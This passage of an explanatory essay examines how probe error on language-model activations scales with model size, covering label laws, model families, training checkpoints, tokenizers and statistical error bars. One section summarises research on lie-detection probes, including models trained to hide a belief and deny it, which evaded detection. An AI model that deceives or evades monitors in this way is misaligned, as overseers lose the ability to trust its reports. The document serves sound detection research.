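| 10,000 | 0.279 | 0.075 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.173 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 3.0 |

Probe error would hardly differ between model sizes with 100 labels per model, but with 1,000 labels the difference would be more than twice as large as with a million. The ratio of the errors peaks at a different label count from the difference, so the choice between the two measures matters here too.

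The label law is approximate, with a root-mean-square deviation of 0.030 and a largest deviation of 0.115 across these 70 measurements. Fitting a separate halfway point for each model, instead of using $B/\sqrt{N}$, reduces the root-mean-square deviation to 0.017 and increases the fitted difference at 1,000 labels from 0.26 to about 0.32. The larger difference is probably more accurate, because the 72B model reached an error of 0.15 with only about 790 labels.

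Gaps between families also depend on the number of labels, because $B$ ranges from 404 for Qwen3.5 to 3,427 for Qwen2.5. At 8B, the halfway point is therefore about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5's fitted lead at 8B is 0.20 with 1,000 labels but only 0.04 with a million, so most of the lead at 1,000 labels comes from how quickly the probe learns.

The square root in the law has less support. Wu and Wei derived it from Qwen2.5, where a free exponent on $N$ is 0.51. Separate fits for other families give 0.64 for Qwen3.5, 0.27 for OLMo-3, 0.16 for Gemma-4 and 0.11 for Ministral-3. These free exponents reduce the typical deviation by at most 0.004, so the data constrain the exponent only weakly. Larger models do seem to need fewer labels, but quadrupling model size may halve the number of labels only in some families.

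For the last-token probe, the error falls more gradually with labels, and the law needs another constant, $g$:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt{N})^g}$$

On truth in Qwen2.5, $g$ is 0.61 and $B$ is 304. The smaller $B$ means this probe gets halfway to its floor with fewer labels. When labels were few, it beat the all-layer probe at every Qwen2.5 size, by as much as 0.28 AUROC for the 72B model with 32 labels. The all-layer probe overtook it at around 10,000 labels in the three largest models and around 32,000 in the others.

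### How well the laws predict larger models

A power law can fit past measurements and still predict badly, so Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to the smallest models of a family and used them to predict the error of the next size up. This required at least four sizes, so they could test only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. At the largest number of labels, the size law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of the 72 predictions. A straight line through the errors of the two largest fitted models, plotted against the logarithm of size, came that close in 54%.

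A margin of 0.02 is generous for this purpose, because on truth in Qwen2.5 the size law predicts that the error will fall by only about 0.011 from 32B to 72B. Predicting that the next model will have the same error as the last one is therefore hard to improve on. Wu and Wei compared the two predictions using relative errors. The size law's prediction was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, and the no-change prediction was in 49%. The size law was closer in 49 of the 72 cases, a moderate advantage.

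Predicting several sizes ahead is a better test because the error changes more. When fitted to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models (up to 3B), the power law predicted the errors at 32B and 72B to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when predicting no change. This is the strongest evidence that the power law describes a regular relationship between error and model size, although it comes from one family.

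The label law predicts less reliably. Only 47% of its predictions were accurate to within 0.02 for whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, at the next model size up. It still helped with choosing between more labels and a larger model. In 45 cases, either option could reach the target error, but one cost at least twice as much as the other. Using the laws led to the cheaper option in 33 of these cases, compared with 26 for the best alternative rule, which is to move to a larger model once the current learning curve has flattened. The laws also predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe on truth at 9,300 labels in Qwen2.5-32B, and the measured crossing was at 9,100.

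### Parameters, width or depth?

Larger models usually have wider activations and more layers, so a trend with parameter count could be due to either. Wu and Wei first compared three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers: Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B (28 layers), Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B (24), and Qwen3.5 4B and 9B (32). Over the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error was on average about 30% lower for the larger model, almost exactly what the size law predicts from the parameter counts. Larger models can therefore have lower probe error without having more layers. But the larger Qwen2.5 model is also more than twice as wide as the smaller one, so these pairs don't separate the effect of parameter count from that of width.

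The 14B and 32B models of Qwen2.5 both have a width of 5,120, but the 32B model has 64 layers instead of 48. Wu and Wei list the number of labels each model needed to reach an error of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. On five of the six tasks, the 32B model needed fewer labels for every target it reached. For example, it reached an error of 0.05 on sycophancy with 2,700 labels, while the 14B model needed 20,000. On truth, the 32B model needed more labels for 0.20 and 0.15 but fewer for 0.10. Greater width is therefore not necessary for improvement either, although this is a single pair of models.

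Wu and Wei also tested which measure of size best predicts the error of a model left out of the fit. They fitted the logarithm of the error with a separate starting level for each task and family and a common slope for each probe type. The typical errors of the predictions for the all-layer probe were:

| Measure of size | All six tasks | Truth only |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.216 | 0.187 |
| Hidden width | 0.219 | 0.156 |
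| Number of probe weights | 0.225 | 0.171 |
| Number of layers | 0.295 | 0.251 |

These errors are in natural-log units, so 0.216 means a typical prediction was off by about 24%. The number of layers is clearly the worst predictor. Parameter count and width are practically tied over the six tasks, and width does better on truth.

The tie is expected because width in Qwen2.5 increases roughly as $N^{0.44}$. If every model followed this pattern exactly, $N^{-0.216}$ would be the same curve as width to the power of $-0.49$, and no amount of data could tell them apart. Only models that depart from the pattern can help distinguish the two explanations, and their results conflict. On truth, the 7B and 32B models have higher errors than the size law predicts. The 32B model is narrow for its size, so its high error fits the width explanation. The 7B model has only 28 layers, fewer than the 3B model,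 but it is wide for its size, so its high error does not fit. Separating the two explanations would require models with the same number of parameters and the same training data but different widths.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the trend. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the all-layer probe grows from 21,504 to 655,360 weights, but the number of labels it needs to get halfway to its error floor on truth falls from 8,177 to 243. The fall is uneven, with 975 labels at 3B and 2,132 at 7B. Overfitting alone would make wider models need more labels, so the difference between true and false statements must be stronger in larger models, or easier to find among the other variation.

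More flexible probes don't help either. When Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe with a neural network of 256 hidden units, AUROC with a million labels changed by $-0.001$ on average over 13 models. Wider activations may still contain more useful features by chance, and Wu and Wei did not test this by probing untrained copies of the models. But when they probed OLMo-3 at several stages of its training, the error fell considerably while the width stayed the same, so width alone can't account for the scores.

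### How many sizes does a slope need?

The seven Qwen2.5 models make it possible to see what a researcher would have concluded from fewer. Wu and Wei fitted the size law to every run of neighbouring sizes, using the all-layer probe on truth:

| Sizes in the run | Largest size divided by smallest | Range of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9–3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 4.3–6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| 4 | 9.5–15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
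| 5 | 21–30 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| 6 | 47–66 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 |

Probe error can appear to rise slightly with model size or to fall by a third with each doubling, depending on which two neighbouring sizes one compares. The estimated trend becomes stable with about four sizes that cover a tenfold range. This is a useful minimum for planning a study, but it comes from one task in one family, and a family whose models scatter more around the trend line would need a wider range.

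Some of the differences between families are uncertain. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, the larger 4.4 times the smaller, and Ministral-3 has three, the largest 3.6 times the smallest. Their slopes of 0.174 and 0.104 are within the range found in short runs of Qwen2.5 sizes, so the data do not show that size matters less in these families than in Qwen2.5. The slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are higher than those of any run of Qwen2.5 sizes that covers a similar range.

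The result for Gemma-4 also depends on how one counts parameters. Wu and Wei count everything that a model loads, including the table of token embeddings. They give the largest Gemma-4 model as 6.1 times the size of the smallest, E2B. This implies that they count about 5 billion parameters for E2B, although its name refers to an effective size of 2 billion. If they used effective sizes for the two smallest models, the slope on truth would fall from 0.335 to roughly 0.2, about the same as for Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 would then be the only family with a clearly steeper slope on truth, and its largest model has only 9 billion parameters.

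The published intervals make the slopes look more certain than they are. Wu and Wei resampled the three seeds of each measurement and refitted the law 200 times, so the intervals reflect variation in the probes' training examples but not the scatter of the models around the line. For Qwen2.5, the 90% interval for $\alpha$ on truth is 0.205 to 0.225, but the fit's standard error of 0.02 implies an interval about four times as wide. For OLMo-3, the published interval is 0.132 to 0.219, which is narrow for a slope based on two models.

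Layer selection also differed slightly between families. For the last-token probe, Wu and Wei tried eight relative depths in Gemma-4 and five in the others. A finer search is more likely to include a good layer. In Qwen2.5, the best layer for truth was between 64% and 80% of the way through the stack at every size, so at least one of the five depths was probably close enough to it. The number of depths tried does not affect the all-layer probe.

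### Evidence from other studies

Nobody seems to have replicated the study yet, but two other studies also found that probes do better on larger or more capable models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under system prompts that told them to be honest or gave them a reason to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with Spearman correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between their performance and a general capability index.

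Unlike parameter counts, such an index puts models from different families on a common scale. But it combines the effects of size and training, so the correlations are weak evidence about the size law. The test questions also differed between models, because Cooney and colleagues kept only those that each model could answer correctly without pressure to lie. The stronger models therefore probably faced harder questions, and the trend might have been steeper if all the models had faced the same ones.

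Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, likewise report that probes for deception and sabotage work better on larger models.

The trend may not extend to lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief or behaviour and deny it when asked. On these models, the two probes and a detector based on answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for prompted lies on the original models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. All 13 models started from models with 27 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether such lies are easier to detect in larger models.

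## How do differences in training and text processing affect the comparison?

Models from different families always differ in more than size. Their developers chose different training texts, tokenizers and later training, and often published only some of the details. In Wu and Wei's results, Qwen3.5 outperforms Qwen2.5 at equal size, which shows how much these choices can matter together, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

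Wu and Wei also ran their last-token truth probe on 39 models outside their main results: 16 post-trained models, 12 pretraining checkpoints, five mixture-of-experts models and six models from two more families. These additional models make it possible to examine some of the differences separately.

### Pretraining

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. All checkpoints of one model have the same size, width and tokenizer, so only training can explain a change in probe error between them. These are the errors for OLMo-3 with a million labels:

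| Point in training | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 steps (32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

For the 7B model, stage 2 cut the error by 30% in only 47,684 steps, compared with about 1.4 million steps in stage 1, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Developers often save their best data for the end of training and lower the learning rate then, and either could explain it.

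The effect of size is stable when both models are at the same training stage. The 32B model's error is 32% lower than the 7B model's at the end of stage 1, and 35% lower both in the released base models and after post-training. But the 7B model at the end of stage 2 has almost the same error as the 32B model at the end of stage 1 (0.105 and 0.103), so a researcher who compared those two would conclude that size makes no difference.

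Differences in training data can also change how probe scores vary with size within a family. Alibaba trained the 0.5B model of Qwen2 on more text than the larger ones, which should raise the smallest model's score and flatten the size slope. Training every size on the same amount of data may also affect the slope. The research group EleutherAI trained all its Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that the smaller Pythia models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A small model's last checkpoint may therefore score lower on a probe than an earlier one, which would make the slope look steeper. Plotting the probe score over all available checkpoints would show whether this happens.

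The mix of training texts also affects probe results. A model family trained on more computer code might score higher on a probe for programming errors and no higher on one for truth. It helps to probe several unrelated properties, because a family that scores higher on all of them probably had better training in general, while a higher score on one may only mean that its data suited that property.

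Families from the same developer can differ a lot as well. Wu and Wei probed three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older family, and got errors from 0.14 to 0.29, higher than in any other family at a similar size. Its slope was 0.33, so the error still fell with size. The other additional family, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, had a slope of 0.42, but that fit uses only the 4B and 8B models. (Wu and Wei list a 47B model among those they probed, but the fit leaves it out.)

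Distillation means training a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one. It could raise a small model's probe score above what its size and data would otherwise give, which would make the difference between small and large models look smaller. It could also lower the score for a property that the larger model's outputs don't reveal. The best check is to probe the same model before distillation. For example, Lugoloobi and Russell's highest score for the difficulty of AMC problems came from DeepSeek-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on outputs of its own larger model. The right comparison would be the Llama model it started from.

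A model may also have seen the probe's own examples in pretraining. If the true half of each minimal pair appears on the web and the false half doesn't, a probe can score well by detecting familiar text. Larger models memorise more, so scores could rise with size even if larger models represent truth no better. Exposure can also lower a score, for example if a model has memorised both halves of the pairs, making them equally familiar. Pythia's training data are public, so a researcher can search them for the examples. For other models, a researcher can write new examples by the same method and check whether some models' scores drop more than others'. Prior exposure is especially a concern for probes of evaluation awareness, because their positive examples are often questions from public benchmarks.

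### Post-training and chat templates

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by training on preferences or rewards. In OLMo-3, post-training lowered the probe error at both sizes. With a million labels, nearly all of the reduction had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. With 1,000 labels, the reduction was larger, and the error at 7B fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

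Mixing base and post-trained models can distort a size slope. The slope is about 0.29 for the two released OLMo-3 base models and for the two final post-trained models. It falls to 0.19 if only the smaller model is post-trained, and rises to 0.39 if only the larger one is.

Wu and Wei also probed the post-trained version of every Qwen2.5 size. With 100,000 labels, the probe error for each post-trained model was 0.60 to 0.87 times that for the base model of the same size. Given the base models' slope of 0.27, a base model would need to be 1.7 to 6.6 times larger to achieve the same improvement. The post-trained models had a similar slope of 0.30, so error still falls with size after post-training. But a law fitted to base models predicted the post-trained models' error badly, overestimating it in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average.

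The newer Qwen models show no such gain. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 extrapolated for that size from the Qwen3.5 base models. That estimate may be too low, because the largest of those base models has only 9 billion parameters.

Part of the gain from post-training in Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 may come from the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Wu and Wei used the template for base models too, and read the activations at its last token. A post-trained model has learned to start its answer there, so its training may have led it to gather information about the message at that point. A base model may have seen few such templates. This would explain why post-training helped most when there were few labels. In Qwen2.5, post-training reduced the number of labels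 that would take a 1B model halfway to its error floor from 281 to 16.

To test this, a researcher can probe the base and post-trained versions with and without the template, at the last token of both the statement and the template. If post-training improves the results only when the template is present, it has probably changed where the model stores the information more than whether the model has it. Templates differ between families, and some insert a system message that the researcher didn't write, so testing on the bare text is also useful for comparing base models from different families.

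### Tokenizers and the last token

One tokenizer may keep the name "Genichi" whole, while another splits it into "Gen", "ich" and "i". A probe on the last token of the name then reads the vector for the whole name in one model and the vector for "i" in the other. The vector for "i" can still carry information about the whole name, but the model has to move that information there from the earlier tokens, which could lower the probe's score. In other cases the extra tokens could help, since they give the model more positions at which to process a word.

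It is safer to define the probe's position by characters, for example as the token that contains the end of the final word, and to report how often the tokenizers split that word differently. Another option is to average over all the word's tokens. If the two methods rank the models differently, the ranking depends on which position is probed.

Probing only the last token can affect how the measured error changes with model size, even when that token is the same text for every model. Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with one that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 10,000 labels, learning the weights lowered the error by 0.046 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only by 0.025 in the 32B model, so using the last token alone made the small model look relatively worse. With 100 labels, the last-token probe had the lower error at every size tested, by 0.028 at 1.5B and 0.065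 at 32B.

Tokenizer differences affect probes that read every token in another way. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe averages scores over 16 tokens at a time in training and cuts each text off at 512 tokens. If one tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens, those 16 tokens cover less of it, and long examples lose more of their ending. Counting how many examples exceed 512 tokens under each tokenizer is an easy check.

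Tokenizers also affect what a model learns. If two models train on a trillion tokens each, but one tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token and the other 3.6, the first model trains on 25% more text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in one setting. It holds the model design and the number of training tokens fixed, but notes that the amount of text still differs for this reason. Some of its tokenizers also had a defect that left out 32 of 128 basic characters, including the left brace. A probe for properties of computer code could fail on a model that uses one of these tokenizers because of a missing character.

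*TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer. They have the same architecture, initial weights and mix of training data, so running the same probe on all 14 would show how much the tokenizer alone affects scores. Some other existing models share a tokenizer. For example, Pythia and MPT-7B-8k both use the one from GPT-NeoX-20B.

### What should count as size?

Parameter count is the usual measure of size, but it is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total. For two of the five that Wu and Wei probed, there is a dense family (one whose models use all their parameters for every token) to compare with:

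| Model | Total / active parameters | Measured error | Dense family's fitted error at total size | At active size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 34.7B / 3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 25.8B / 4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

On the fitted lines, dense models of about 13B and 15B parameters would have these errors. On a logarithmic scale, both sizes are closer to the total parameter count than to the active count, though the Qwen3.5 estimate again extrapolates well beyond the largest model on its line. It is sensible to fit the slope once with each count and see whether the conclusion changes.

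The other three models also activate about 3 billion parameters per token. Their errors were 0.058 for Nemotron-3 Nano (30B in total), 0.070 for Nemotron-3.5 Lightning (30B) and 0.092 for Kimi-Linear (48B). Kimi-Linear has the most total parameters of the five and the highest error, so neither the active nor the total parameter count makes models from different developers comparable.

Whether to count the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, matters mostly for small models. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. In its smallest model, which has a width of 896, the table takes up 136 million parameters, or 28% of the total. In the 72B model, the input and output tables together make up about 3%. Leaving embedding tables out of the parameter counts would lower the slope on truth slightly, from 0.216 to about 0.20. The change is much larger for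 Gemma-4, whose two smallest models have especially large embedding tables.

Training compute accounts for the amount of data as well as model size, since it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Qwen2-7B has 14 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model, but it took only about eight times the compute because it was trained on 7 trillion tokens and the smaller model on 12 trillion. If the probe error halved between them, the slope would be 0.26 in parameters and 0.33 in compute. Compute still doesn't account for data quality or distillation from a larger model.

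A further option is to measure what the models can do. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced this approach with about 100 public models. They assumed that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's benchmark scores, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. In simplified form, for model $i$ in family $f$ and benchmark $j$,

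$$s_i = a_f + b_f \log C_i, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_j \cdot s_i + c_j)}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the model's training compute and $s_i$ is its list of capabilities. The constants $a_f$ and $b_f$ depend on the model family, while $w_j$ and $c_j$ depend on the benchmark and are the same for all models. In practice, researchers derive the capabilities from benchmark scores using principal component analysis, so they don't need to know the compute. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), these laws predict performance more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter counts.

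Probe error can be plotted against capability, as measured by benchmarks, instead of parameter count. If Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 then fall on one curve, Qwen3.5's lower error at 8B is consistent with its higher general capability. If they don't, the families differ in something the benchmarks don't measure.

A single capability score may be too coarse for comparing probe results across models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that scaling patterns depend on the skill and the model family, and that no single law describes them well. Benchmarks can also overlap with the property under study. For example, truth probes and many benchmarks both depend on what the model knows, so adjusting for capability may remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. And if a developer trained on questions like those in the benchmarks, its models'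 probe scores will look poor for their measured capability. I would therefore compare models by capability in addition to size.

### A probe followed through training

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed checkpoints of five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each prompt assigns tasks to several named items, continues with unrelated text and then queries the task of one item. The probe reads a middle layer at the last token and predicts that item's task from 25 candidates. With six tasks in the prompt, a probe that detected only which tasks appear would be right one time in six, so the null baseline is 0.167 rather than $1/25$.

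In the 160M and 410M Pythia models, accuracy did not clearly rise during training and ended at or barely above chance by this standard. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, it rose to between 0.65 and 0.71. Because all Pythia models trained on the same data, these results are better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison across model families. But accuracy seems to jump between 410M and 1B and then level off, whereas Wu and Wei found a steady fall in error.

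The plateau may be partly due to the probe. A second implementation, with different code and a layer chosen on separate examples, reached an accuracy of 0.972 on the finished 1.4B model. Accuracy on the final layer was only about 0.38. The procedure therefore changes this model's score by far more than the 0.06 spread among the models from 1B to 6.9B.

For OLMo-2, accuracy ended at 2.33 times the baseline at 1B, 1.20 times at 7B and 1.58 times at 13B. The 7B series covers only the first 34 billion tokens of training, which could explain its low value. More seriously, the release omits the code for the OLMo-2 probes, so nobody can check how Ravulapalli and Chadha built the test prompts or chose the layers. These results can't confirm or contradict the pattern in Pythia.

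During OLMo-2-7B's post-training, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, much like the gain in OLMo-3. A separate test, on a model undergoing reinforcement learning for coding, compared a probe trained at the starting checkpoint with new probes trained at each later one. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the new probes' fell only to 0.792. Reusing the old probe would have roughly doubled the apparent loss, so comparing readability between checkpoints requires a new probe for each.

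### Repeated training runs

Training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a different model. Most model families include only one run per size, so a difference in probe results between two sizes may be partly due to chance.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much probe results vary between training runs of Pythia by training nine more models at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. They probed seven properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. The scores were similar across runs and changed in similar ways during training. Larger models did better, but this depended on the score used. Relative code length ended up about the same at every size for sentence structure and parts of speech, while for sentiment and names it was 5 to 10 percentage points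 better in the larger models.

Runs with similar average scores can still behave differently. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs of the same size was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally common answers, two runs would give the same answer about 62% of the time. Two of the 50 runs, both at 410M, were outliers with sudden jumps in training loss. A researcher with one 410M model would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

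Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*. The original model still fell outside the range of these runs on two benchmarks, possibly because of small differences in the training setup. They distinguish claims about one model from claims about the procedure that produced it. The claim that Qwen2.5-7B encodes truth better than Qwen2.5-3B can be tested on those two models alone, but the claim that larger models encode truth better is about the procedure, so a test of it has to allow for variation between runs.

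The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, randomly resamples both runs and test examples with replacement, then averages the scores. Repeating this many times shows how much the average varies. To compare two architectures, the method resamples each one's runs separately. The proof covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy, but Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for AUROC too.

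More test examples can't make up for having a single run. Suppose AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the test set adds an independent error of 0.003. With one run per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is

$$\sqrt{2\,(0.02^2 + 0.003^2)} \approx 0.029$$

so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to the seeds. Five runs of each model reduce the standard error to 0.013, while a perfect test set with one run each reduces it only to 0.028. For models with billions of parameters, the variation between runs is mostly unknown. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7B models with different seeds, but its developers have not released the checkpoints.

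## How can results from several models and families be combined?

A probe score depends on the test examples, the random sample of training labels, the dataset or prompt chosen for the property, and the language model's training run. A trend with size also depends on which sizes are included, and an average over families depends on which families are included. Most error bars cover only one or two of these six sources of variation.

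| Error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or bootstrap over test examples | Choice of test examples | The other five sources |
| Spread over probe seeds | The probe's training sample | Test examples, datasets, training runs, sizes, families |
| Standard error of a slope in one family | Scatter of the sizes around the line, including differences between training runs | Datasets, other families |
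| Interval over all models pooled | Scatter between models | Resemblance within families, datasets |
| Random-effects interval over families | Differences between families and the noise within them | Datasets that every family shares |

The second row shows a common mistake. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If each model always gives the same answers, rerunning the test gives the same scores, so the spread over runs is zero. With a new random set of 100 questions, though, each count would vary with a standard deviation of 5. Repeating a probe with new seeds on one fixed test set likewise doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of test examples.

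Wu and Wei computed the intervals for their slopes by resampling three seeds, so those intervals belong in this row too. Resampling only three values also makes the standard error about 18% too small on average. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests that such problems are widespread, citing an estimate by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

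### The standard error of one AUROC

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(q_2 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

with

$$q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $q_1$ approximates the chance that two random positive examples both score above the same negative one, and $q_2$ the chance that one positive example scores above two random negative ones. For an AUROC of 0.75 with 200 examples per class, $q_1 = 0.6$, $q_2 = 0.643$, and the standard error is 0.024. At the same AUROC, the standard error is 0.049 with 50 examples per class and 0.011 with 1,000.

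The formula assumes that the examples are unrelated, and related examples can make its error estimate too large or too small. The two halves of a minimal pair share most of their words, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which cancels some of the noise and makes the estimate too large. Examples about one topic have the opposite effect, because if one is hard for the probe, the others probably are too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Wu and Wei's truth statements cover only 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties, so their 36,000 test examples may also be equivalent to far fewer unrelated ones.

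The bootstrap works in both cases if it resamples whole groups. For the truth data, a researcher would draw relations at random with replacement, keep all the minimal pairs in each drawn relation, compute the AUROC, and repeat this about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of those AUROCs is the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but his formulas for averages don't apply directly to AUROC, because it compares every positive example with every negative one.

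### Comparing two models on the same examples

Suppose one model has an AUROC of 0.75 and another 0.80, both with 200 examples per class. The standard errors are 0.024 and 0.022. If the two models had been tested on different examples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.024^2 + 0.022^2} \approx 0.033$$

and a difference of 0.05 would be only 1.5 standard errors. But researchers usually run all models on the same examples, and the examples that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If a test set happens to contain many hard examples, both scores fall and the difference changes little. With a correlation $r$ between the errors of the two AUROCs, the standard error becomes

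$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

At $r = 0.7$ the standard error is 0.018, so the same difference of 0.05 is now 2.8 standard errors, only because the analysis changed.

A researcher can find the interval without estimating $r$ by computing both AUROCs on each bootstrap sample, subtracting one from the other, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. This requires the probe's score on every example from every model, so it helps if studies publish these scores as well as the AUROCs.

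Wang shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable in an unpaired test and by about 8 in a paired one. Averaging several answers to each problem in a paired test lowers the required difference to 2–4 points. A probe gives the same score each time it is run on the same text, so the closest equivalent is averaging over probes trained with different seeds.

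*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that errors overlap between models. The study compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The study measured errors in answers, not in probe scores, so a study of probes should measure the correlation in its own data.

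### Twenty models may count as seven

Similarity between models makes a comparison of two of them more precise, but it makes an average over many of them less certain. Models in a family usually share much of their training data. If Alibaba's data contained an unusual number of encyclopedia articles, probes for truth might score higher on all seven Qwen2.5 models. A study that treated the seven models as independent observations would count this one effect seven times.

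Suppose a researcher wants the average probe score over $n$ models, in families of $m$ models each. If the scores of two models from the same family have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is as precise as one over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent models. For 20 models in five families of four, with $\rho = 0.6$, this gives $20/(1 + 3 \times 0.6) \approx 7.1$. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{2.8} \approx 1.7$ times the naive one. Wu and Wei's 20 models are split unevenly, with 7, 4, 4, 3 and 2 per family, which would lower the number further, to 6.2, if each model had equal weight.

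Adding more sizes from the same five families can't raise the effective number of models above $5/0.6 \approx 8.3$. Twenty models from ten families would have an effective number of 12.5. Probing two models from a new family is therefore better for estimating an average than probing two more from a family already included.

A size slope compares models within a family. If good training data lower the error of every Qwen2.5 model by the same fraction, the whole line shifts but its slope stays the same. Testing more sizes in a family makes the estimate of its slope more precise, but it can't show how much slopes vary between families.

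Counting the rows in a results table can overstate the evidence even more. Odonnat and colleagues report 95% intervals for averages over 270 pairs of a vision model and a dataset, but those pairs come from 15 models, in four families, and 18 datasets. Wu and Wei partly accounted for this problem when they compared the size law with a prediction of no change. Their 72 predictions reuse the same models and tasks, so they resampled the 36 combinations of probe, task and family instead of the individual predictions. The size law's share of accurate predictions was 24 percentage points higher, with an interval from 8 to 39. All 36 combinations still come from three families, so the interval mostly leaves out how much a fourth family might differ.

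### When pooling reverses a trend

Resemblance within families can also bias a trend. Take three invented families, each with three sizes:

| Family | Sizes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A, newest | 1B, 2B, 4B | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 |
| B | 4B, 8B, 16B | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 |
| C, oldest | 16B, 32B, 64B | 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 |

In every family, AUROC rises by 0.02 with each doubling of model size, but a single line fitted to all nine models falls by 0.02 per doubling because the older families have both larger models and lower scores. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. An ordinary significance test on that line gives $p = 0.03$, so a researcher who ignored the families would report a statistically significant trend in the wrong direction.

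The opposite arrangement would exaggerate the trend. Exaggeration is the more likely error in studies such as Li and Kim's, where most of the small models come from old families.

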